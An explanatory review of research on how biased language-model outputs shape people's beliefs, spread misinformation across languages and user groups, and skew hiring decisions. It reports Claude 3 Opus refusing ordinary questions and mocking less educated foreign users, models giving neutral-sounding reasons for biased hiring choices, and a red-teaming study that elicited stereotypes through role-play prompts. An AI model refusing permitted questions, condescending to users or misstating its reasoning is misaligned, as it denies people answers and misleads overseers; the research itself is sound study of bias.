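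People also learned from accurate algorithms. In another task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm, and their estimates of the share rose when they worked with a biased one. The two algorithms influenced them equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

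### Following a description on the screen

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) used text from a language model. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photos of strangers and chose character traits that matched their first impressions. Earlier research had measured how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so the researchers could score how stereotyped the choices were. Participants first chose alone and then with advice.

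In the last two experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 wrote using three traits the researchers supplied. Some participants got stereotyped descriptions, with typically male traits for men and typically female ones for women. Others got reversed or neutral descriptions. Stereotyped descriptions made people's choices more stereotyped than before, while reversed descriptions reversed their bias, so that they gave men more typically female traits than they gave women. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment but not in the other.

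The effects were large. In the final experiment, stereotyped suggestions produced a gap between the traits people chose for men and for women that was 51% of the gap if they had followed every suggestion. Reversed suggestions produced a gap of 40% in the opposite direction. Allan and colleagues take this difference, which was not statistically significant in either GPT-3.5 experiment, as a sign that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. But people's choices were already stereotyped at the start, so the reversed suggestions had to move them further to produce an equal gap. If the initial gap were, hypothetically, 10% of the maximum, the stereotyped suggestions would have moved people by 41 percentage points and the reversed ones by 50.

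Participants knew nothing about the strangers apart from their faces, and the advice stayed on the screen while they chose. The experiments therefore show that people follow a stereotyped description when they have little else to go on, but not that the descriptions changed anyone's view of men and women. The researchers put the stereotypes into the descriptions deliberately, so the results don't measure how often GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, would have produced them in ordinary use.

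### Stereotypes and replies in a social media feed

People's bias changed much less when researchers measured it after people could no longer see the text. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,247 people in the United States read ten short exchanges written like social media posts. The control group read only about neutral subjects such as pets and travel. For the other three groups, five of the exchanges contained a stereotype, such as "women are just bad at science", and a reply. One group saw noncommittal replies. The other two saw counter-stereotypes written by ChatGPT, which challenged the stereotype either by giving facts against it or by pointing out that anyone can have the trait in question.

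Participants then took an Implicit Association Test on gender, family and careers. They also answered direct questions about their views on women.

Readers rated both kinds of counter-stereotype at 63 or 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, but neither kind significantly reduced bias overall on the association test or the direct questions. The unchallenged stereotypes didn't significantly increase it either.

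Kiritchenko and colleagues also report differences between subgroups. People over 35 showed less implicit bias after reading the facts than the control group did (p = 0.01), while younger women showed more (p = 0.09). They call both results significant, although the second misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. The study compared two kinds of reply across several combinations of age and gender, so a few differences of this size are likely to appear by chance.

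Readers saw only five posts, which is little exposure. The posts were also crude, so the finding may not apply to the kind of stereotype that *StereoTales* found in models' fiction. A reader can easily disagree with a post calling women bad at science, but a hospital story where every nurse happens to be a woman contains no claim to disagree with.

Readers might also discount a stereotype if they knew a machine had produced it. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 122 Spanish speakers, who rated their agreement with statements about men and women. Half the statements, such as "Men suppress their feelings", came from Google's autocomplete. People had written the other half to describe well-established facts, such as that women hold fewer positions of power. Some questionnaires included a notice that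 AI had generated some of the statements.

The notice had no overall effect on reaction times or on agreement, which averaged 3.6 out of 5 with or without it. The one exception was that people took 309 milliseconds longer over the human-written statements when they had seen the notice. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may scrutinise AI-generated text less than human writing, but their experiment gives little support for this because the notice didn't say which statements came from AI and the researchers didn't measure what participants believed before reading them. They tested the effect of the notice, not whether the statements themselves change anyone's mind.

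Labels mattered more to Glickman and Sharot's participants. When the program disagreed with them about the faces, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was a program, but only 17% of the time if they thought it was another person. This may be because people expect a trained program to be better than they are at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but already have their own opinions about men and women.

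### Writing with a slanted assistant

Other experiments test whether people's opinions change when they write with a model's help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant suggested ways to continue their sentences, always favouring one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be able to vote, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News).

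In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's side. They differed from the control group's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. That is equivalent to almost half of the participants each moving one full step, such as from "neutral" to "agree".

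About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too, so the shift can't come only from people defending words they had let the assistant write. According to the published abstract, reproduced on the blog beSpacific, similar suggestions had a weaker effect when they were shown as ordinary, fixed text, so reading them doesn't explain the whole shift either. Meeting an argument in the middle of writing a sentence seems to make it more persuasive, though it isn't clear why.

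Most participants did not notice the slant. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had tried warning people about it both before and after the writing task, and attitudes still shifted. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), where people also wrote with an opinionated assistant, participants said they felt in control of their text. One who disagreed with the assistant accepted a few of its suggestions anyway, while thinking about how to delete them. People who feel that they can always delete a suggestion may not think it could influence them.

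*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favored one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and they were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. The 2026 experiments found a similar shift on political questions.

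A model's slant can also reach other readers in text that carries a person's name. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom gave their views on political issues, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned those views into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the participants changed only 23%, mostly in small ways. Many of the other 77% may already have been accurate.

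These writing experiments show that an assistant can change a person's opinion of the death penalty when its makers deliberately slant every suggestion. None of the experiments was about stereotypes. An assistant that usually continues "the nurse said that" with "she" has a much weaker slant, and any effect on what its users think about nurses can only be inferred from experiments on other subjects.

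### When the stereotype is about the reader

Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse at a task when they are aware of a stereotype that their group is bad at it, because they worry about confirming the stereotype. In the usual example, women do worse on a maths test after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at maths. If this is right, a tutoring chatbot that writes stereotyped word problems could lower a student's marks even if she doesn't believe the stereotype.

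Stereotype threat has held up poorly in large replications. In 2018, Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts published an experiment with 2,064 Dutch secondary school students. A journal had approved the design before they collected the data. They found no overall effect on girls' maths scores. An earlier review by Flore and Wicherts had found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments that showed the effect. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention a study in which fourth-grade girls did better on a maths test when its cover showed a boy boasting about his geometry. Stereotype threat is therefore a weak basis for claiming that biased chatbots lower anyone's performance.

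The evidence of distress is more direct. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 South Korean students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Such universities have a derogatory name, *jibangdae*, and employers and others often treat their graduates as less able. Participants spent 45 minutes red-teaming a chatbot, which means trying to make it misbehave so that developers can fix the problem. They tried to get it to express the stereotype about people like them. For example, one asked it to play a parent gossiping about a tutor's degree. Participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

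Participants completed the same questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose sharply (d = 1.08), as did negative feelings (about 1.0), and participants became more conscious of stigma (0.71). Each figure is the average change divided by how much the changes varied from person to person, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.46 for the photos of financial managers. Collective self-esteem, which is how people regard their group and think others regard it, fell by 0.47. That result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and with so few people and so many measures it could easily be due to chance. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

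Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Several thought the chatbot's answers showed what society privately thinks. One said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me". These participants knew that the model had learned from a vast number of people, which made its answers harder to dismiss than an insult from one stranger.

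In interviews afterwards, participants also described benefits. Some were proud of a successful attack even when the answer hurt them, and some felt they were protecting others from the same treatment. Many said they had learned to trust chatbots less. Fourteen wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. Some found it comforting when a chatbot refused or argued against the stereotype. However, the researchers had introduced the task as a way to make AI safer, which may have encouraged participants to describe it as worthwhile.

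The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of reading the answers from that of the task. To write their prompts, participants deliberately recalled times when people had looked down on them, which could be upsetting without any chatbot. Those who found the task more frustrating also had a larger rise in negative feelings. Very few users spend 45 minutes asking a chatbot to disparage their degree, so the distress was probably greater than in everyday use. But the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and such people might have reacted more strongly. The researchers did not test participants' performance on any task afterwards, or contact them later to see whether the distress had passed.

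### From one session to years of use

A short experiment could overstate the effect of ordinary use. Participants see a lot of material in a short time, all biased in the same direction, and answer questions about it immediately. Outside the laboratory, a person reads a biased story among hundreds of unrelated texts and also meets real nurses and financial managers. Glickman and Sharot's participants started with a slight bias towards "more sad", which disappeared with practice before they had seen any of the program's answers.

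It could also understate the effect, because the bias people learned from the program was still growing when the experiment ended. Children, a particular concern for Glickman and Sharot, may be more impressionable than the adults who volunteer for online studies.

Which of these matters more depends largely on how quickly the effects fade. Suppose that each exposure moves a person a fraction k of the remaining distance towards the model's view, and that a fraction f of the total shift wears off before the next exposure. Over many exposures, the shift settles at this share of the distance:

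k(1 − f) / [1 − (1 − k)(1 − f)]

If k and f are both 1%, the person ends up about halfway to the model's view. If k is 1% and f is 10%, the shift never exceeds about 8%, however long the person uses the model. These numbers are invented and real people are more complicated, but the two cases would look almost the same after a single exposure. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to test the same people again days or weeks later.

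Even a shift that fades within minutes can matter if someone makes a decision in that time. A manager who reads a model's summary of a job applicant often decides while the summary is still on the screen, as Allan and colleagues' participants did.

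## How does bias lead to misinformation?

Most of the false statements that chatbots make have nothing to do with anyone's social group. For example, chatbots often gave wrong answers about how to vote before the United States midterm elections of November 2026. A nonprofit founded by Gardner commissioned tests of seven AI products, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a stated fact wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Error rates on these questions ranged from about 10% for ChatGPT to 25% for Copilot and 33% for Claude.

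*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots with addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race for an address in Missouri. The chatbots' mistakes often came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that accuracy improved, although chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

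A language model's misinformation is biased when the falsehoods are about a particular group, or when some groups receive more of them than others. If a model tells voters in Missouri about a Senate race that doesn't exist, it misleads Black and White voters equally, so the error is misinformation but not bias.

### From an association to a stated fact

A model can state a false fact about someone because the fact would be true of many similar people. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on how this happens with facts that are rare in the training text. A fact that appears in thousands of passages leaves a much stronger trace in the model than one that appears twice. When the model has only a faint trace of the true answer, it can lower its average error in training by predicting the typical answer. In the paper's example, a model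 describes a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

Turning the model's probabilities into text can then exaggerate the pattern. Suppose a user asks what a little-known Jewish man in 1920s Vienna did for a living, and the model gives "merchant" a probability of 40% and each of 30 other jobs 2% (these numbers are invented). If the program always picks the most probable job, it will call every such man a merchant. Many programs instead discard the least probable options and choose at random among the rest, weighted by probability. If this one keeps "merchant" and ten other jobs, it will choose "merchant" 40/(40 + 20), or 67%, of the time. Either way, the answer "merchant" appears as a plain statement of fact, with no sign that the model gave it a probability of 40%.

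Each of these mistakes looks like an ordinary slip on its own. But over thousands of answers, many Jewish tailors are described as merchants and few merchants as tailors, so the errors add up to a stereotype. *StereoTales* found a similar pattern in fiction, where there is no correct answer.

This explanation applies mainly to obscure people and subjects. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models lose fewer rare facts, and a chatbot with web search can look some of them up. Further training encourages models to hedge or decline to answer when asked about obscure subjects. Good examples of a recent chatbot stating a falsehood about a whole group are hard to find outside medicine, where the best-known cases involve false beliefs about race. The mechanism is plausible, but it is unclear how often it produces such claims today.

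Users can also supply the falsehood. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the day's news, then added false details to some of the questions. Models that answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the altered ones right. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A student who asks why immigrants caused a rise in burglaries, in a city where burglaries fell, might therefore get a fluent explanation of a rise that never happened. However, the study altered news details rather than claims about social groups, and chatbots may be more likely to reject a false premise that insults someone.

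### Different answers for different users

A model may also answer the same question correctly for one person and wrongly for another. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this by placing a short biography of the user before each question. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

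The researchers used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. One biography described the user as a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another as an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English was imperfect. A third described Jimmy, who had little schooling and fixed cars in a small Texas town, and a fourth described Alexei, who had little schooling, came from a Russian village and wrote in broken English. Other biographies varied the user's country, gender and education. The researchers also asked every question without a biography, and they counted each response as correct, incorrect or refused.

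The models refused these shares of the questions:

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude showed a large difference, and only for users who were both foreign and less educated. A test of only less educated Americans and highly educated foreigners would have missed it.

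Claude was asked which kind of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When the prompt included no user biography, it answered "nuclear" and explained why. When the biography described a less educated Russian, it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also refused to tell a less educated foreign user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. It withheld answers from some less educated users from Iran or Russia on other subjects, including nuclear power, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks.

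Poole-Dayan and colleagues then read the refusals and judged 43.74% of those Claude gave to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, so if the same rate of condescension held for them alone, about 4.8% of their questions (0.109 × 0.437) would have received such a reply. In some replies, Claude imitated broken English. In others, it told the user that the question seemed to lie outside his experience of village life, although his biography did not say what he knew about the subject. In one mocking reply quoted in the paper, Claude still gave the correct answer, telling Alexei in broken English that the diagram in question was a bar graph.

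All three models were also significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy dropped most clearly. In one experiment, the researchers matched the biographies closely except for education and country. Claude got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. Refusals lower accuracy here, so part of Claude's drop comes from withheld answers, which leave users uninformed but not misinformed.

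The same experiment shows why a question with no biography is a poor baseline for measuring bias. Almost any biography seems to have lowered the accuracy of Llama 3, a small model, on the science questions. Its accuracy fell from 88.7% with no biography to 66.0% for the less educated Iranian, which alone would suggest severe bias, but it also fell to 67.4% for the highly educated American. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 did better for the less educated Iranian than with no biography. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. The evidence of bias is much stronger for Claude 3 Opus, because its accuracy differed by about 25 percentage points between the highly educated American and the less educated Iranian.

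Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested. The training text may reflect the prejudice that many native English speakers have against non-native speakers. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match their mistaken beliefs, which would teach a model to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. Training a model to avoid misleading people may teach it to withhold answers from users who seem unlikely to understand them.

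The biographies were partly caricatures, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the results. Alexei's biography mentions his river, his folk music and his old car, so the model may have responded to those details as much as to his schooling. Few people describe themselves at such length before asking a question. The study examined what three models wrote for invented people in 2024, so it doesn't show whether anyone came to believe something false.

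### Whether newer models do the same

Giving a model a biography of its user is less artificial when the chatbot already keeps notes on that user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues name ChatGPT's memory feature as a risk for this reason, but they did not test it. The closest evidence is OpenAI's own 2024 study of names stored in ChatGPT, which found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between races. But a name reveals far less than a biography, and the study did not examine users' education.

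Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who state their identity with users who only reveal it through dialect. They asked two small downloadable models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete Wikipedia sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English and did not mention race, they almost never refused. Their sentences were then slightly closer to Wikipedia's, which is only a rough guide to accuracy, but also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Developers may have trained the models to be cautious about words such as "Black", and people who use such words about themselves may get fewer answers as a side effect.

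Non-native English seems to lower the quality of answers even when users don't say where they are from. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected real requests for writing help, many of them in Chinese. They used a model to translate the Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 downloadable models. A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it met the original request.

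The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but requests with weak organisation or a poor vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. Fluency had several components, each scored from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one component raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the worst score to the best would add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

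One of those components was how fully the request developed its ideas. A human assistant would also do worse with a vague request, so some of the gap may be justified and not count as bias by the definition used here, though the user still gets a worse letter. Zhou and colleagues studied writing tasks, so their results do not show that less fluent users receive more falsehoods.

Two studies from 2025 measured accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions rephrased in Chicano English, a variety common among Mexican Americans. The test included questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Of the MMLU questions each model had already answered correctly in standard English, GPT-4o-mini got 2.6% wrong after the rephrasing, and the small Gemma 2B got 6.0% wrong. Scores could only fall because the study left out questions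 the model had first answered incorrectly. Some of the drop is probably due to models changing some answers at random after any rewording.

*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions of harmful drug effects and found the opposite gap in one model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which was more accurate for users with less education than for postgraduates.

Newer models therefore still respond to signs of who the user is, but the differences are mostly small and do not always disadvantage the same people. None of these four studies repeated the biography test on a leading 2026 model, so they do not show whether a current Claude would still refuse Alexei three times as often.

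### Worse answers by language and region

The gaps are more consistent when people ask in different languages. For their main test, Suzgun and colleagues collected articles each day from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write each service's articles in its own language. A model used each day's articles to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a detail such as a figure or a place. Over 14 days in February 2026, six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

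Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% of its answers correct, GPT-5 got 85.0%, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 69.0%. Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where their combined accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The five chatbots other than GPT-4o-mini got about 16% of Hindi answers wrong (an average of 19.6 errors a day on 125 answers), compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages.

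The chatbots' scores in Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish were all within about two and a half points of their English score, so the gap in Hindi isn't common to every language other than English. The models also wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service published more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. When the researchers compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

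Most of the errors seem to come from the search. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For one question, about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots repeated the 10% to 12% given in English-language sources. Across all languages, failing to find relevant material caused 38.8% of the errors, and finding a related source with different details caused another 32.7%.

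The test scores an answer of 10% to 12% as wrong, but that figure may be correct for another year or another definition of a merchant sailor. The Hindi gap therefore overstates how many outright false answers Hindi speakers received. Even so, someone who asks about a story in the Hindi news and gets a figure from an English website has not learned what the story reported and has no easy way to notice the mismatch.

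The test probably overstated the chatbots' accuracy in other ways. BBC articles are easy to find online, and multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses. When the researchers repeated the test for one day without answer options, overall accuracy dropped from 86.9% to about 71%. The test also covered only languages with large news industries. Badhe and colleagues cite severe drops in performance in Amharic and Sepedi, and worse results when people type Indian languages in the Latin alphabet, as many do in text messages.

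Spanish speakers in the United States faced a similar problem with voting information. In Gardner's data, 32% of Spanish voting questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish. A refusal is less dangerous than a wrong deadline, but the voter still has to find the answer elsewhere.

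In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six leading models on US election procedures for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. These models also did worse in Spanish than in English, and de la Fuente suggested that a shortage of Spanish sources might be one reason. Before the 2024 election, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that most models performed worse in Spanish, though GPT-4 and Gemini were about equally accurate in both languages.

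### Political slant and selective truth

A chatbot can also mislead people without stating anything false, by choosing facts that favour one side. Researchers can measure this slant in several ways, each with a weakness. They can give a model an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of different groups of people. Badhe and colleagues cite research of this kind in which models trained on human ratings moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. But few users ask a chatbot to fill in a survey. Researchers can also run a paired test, asking the model to defend a left-wing policy and then a right-wing one, but one policy may have better evidence behind it. Or they can ask experts to judge the model's ordinary answers, but the result then depends on the experts' own idea of balance.

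Forum AI, a company that tests chatbots on news and current events, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and used expert judges to assess the answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many answers leaned towards a party.

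Chatbots seem to rarely endorse political parties directly. *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (Catalan News, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. A chatbot that doesn't endorse a party can still give a one-sided account of the issues.

A selection of true facts can seriously mislead a reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants to know whether a rent cap helped tenants, and that there are eight sound findings, four favourable and four unfavourable. Each favourable finding should double the odds that the cap helped, and each unfavourable one should halve them. A user who starts at even odds and reads all eight ends at even odds. A user who reads only the four favourable ones ends at 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, without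 reading a single false statement. A chatbot could mislead users about a social group in the same way, by answering a question about immigrants with four accurate reports of crimes that immigrants committed.

The reader is misled only if she assumes the four findings are a fair sample. She would probably be suspicious of a campaign leaflet, but many people seem to think chatbots are neutral. In a poll reported by Anchor Change, a newsletter written by one of Forum AI's experts, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts.

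The user's wording can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. When Gardner's researchers asked questions that repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of the chatbots' citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. Partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%. This happened whichever chatbot answered, so two voters who ask about the same candidate in different words may read different facts even if the model favours neither party.

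## When do biased outputs lead to unequal decisions about jobs and services?

Researchers have tested more links between biased text and actual harm in hiring than in any other field. In experiments, people usually follow a model's biased advice about job applicants when they have no strong reason to reject it. It is less clear which groups current models favour. Some tests find a preference for men, others find one for women or Black applicants, and some find no difference.

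### How a résumé test works

A résumé test is a paired test in which the model takes the employer's role. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one on 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

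Most pairs show no difference in treatment because both applicants get the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It selected only the White applicant for interview in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, whereas an even split would be 698 each. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. A similar comparison by gender found a gap of 1.92 points in favour of men for the same model.

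Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues tested 12 of the newer models on gender, and ten favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku did so most strongly, by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because developers changed the later stages of training. That fits the results, but the test included only one older-generation model, and the researchers did not examine developers' training methods.

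### When is a gap large?

In US employment law, a common measure of gaps between groups is the selection-rate ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, and the ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. If an employer interviews 30% of female applicants and 45% of male applicants, the ratio is 30/45, or 0.67. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory. However, the employer can still show that the method picks people who do the job better, and in a small pool the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance.

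A bias of a few percentage points matters most for jobs where very few applicants get an interview, because the same gap then makes a larger relative difference to their chances. In Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment with human employers, about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names got a call back, compared with 9.7% of those with White-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 points and a ratio of 0.67. If a model instead approved 47% of one group and 50% of another, the gap would be similar, at 3 points, but the ratio would be 0.94.

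The ratio also differs from a résumé test in that it compares real applicants, whose qualifications may vary. An employer can therefore fall below 0.8 even if its model ignores names, or stay above 0.8 even if its model penalises a group whose members happen to be better qualified. The ratio may also matter less to the government at present. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, has halted investigations into unintentional discrimination of this kind, according to *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025).

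### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of model. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the race comparisons and female-associated names in only 11% of the gender comparisons. These are percentages of comparisons, not of applicants, and many of the gender comparisons showed no clear preference. An embedding model used this way produces only a similarity score, so the training that teaches a chatbot to give fair answers may not affect it. The result is often quoted as if it described chatbots.

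Bias in a model's decisions can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then chose again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman more often, but their judgements were closer to parity when they assessed each CV separately.

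But models choosing between two people don't always favour women. *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men*, by Sugat Chaturvedi of Ahmedabad University and others, used 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. Six small downloadable models, including Llama 3.1 8B, chose between equally qualified men and women and called back significantly fewer women, especially for better-paid jobs. The study differs from the others in country, models and job advertisements, and any of these could explain the opposite result.

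Models that show little bias in a simple test can show more when the task includes realistic detail. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports hardly any bias when models were given a simple hiring task and told not to discriminate. The researchers then added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the instruction not to discriminate remained. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men in every model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

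A demand for the top 10% can nudge a model towards minority applicants. Praise for diversity on a careers page might have a similar effect, but it would not explain this one. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, so their written reasoning did not help to find the bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal values. They located the values that differed between, for example, Black and White applicants and moved them to the midpoint between the two groups, which brought every gap below 2.5 points.

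Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models with short prompts that lacked this kind of detail and found no significant differences between groups. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points, a ratio above 0.99. This is good evidence that current models treat the two groups almost equally when a request contains little besides a résumé. It doesn't show how the same models treat applicants when the prompt includes a company's own instructions and culture statement.

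A model can also favour one group on one measure and a different group on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés for each of six racial and ethnic groups. Five mostly older models then estimated each person's salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. DeepSeek's model estimated men's pay about 2% higher, but the DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' test (possibly a different version) offered women more interviews.

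The versions differed in wording as well as names. The men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording and the names separately. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they played a senior expert. Where these signs of gender had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

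When a model estimates a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same record, the estimate may accurately reflect a labour market that pays men more. It becomes an allocational harm if an employer bases an offer on it, because the woman is then paid less than him, even if the model was slightly more likely to recommend her for an interview.

### What people do with biased advice

In most companies, a person makes the decision with advice from a model, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment on hiring, which tested whether human reviewers correct the model's bias.

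The researchers recruited people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs. Eight had high status and pay, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight had low status and pay, such as housekeeper and usher. Each screening showed five male candidates: two White men, two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one man who was plainly unqualified. Other people had rated the four qualified men's résumés beforehand as similar in quality. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student association, indicated race. Participants had four minutes to pick three of the five men.

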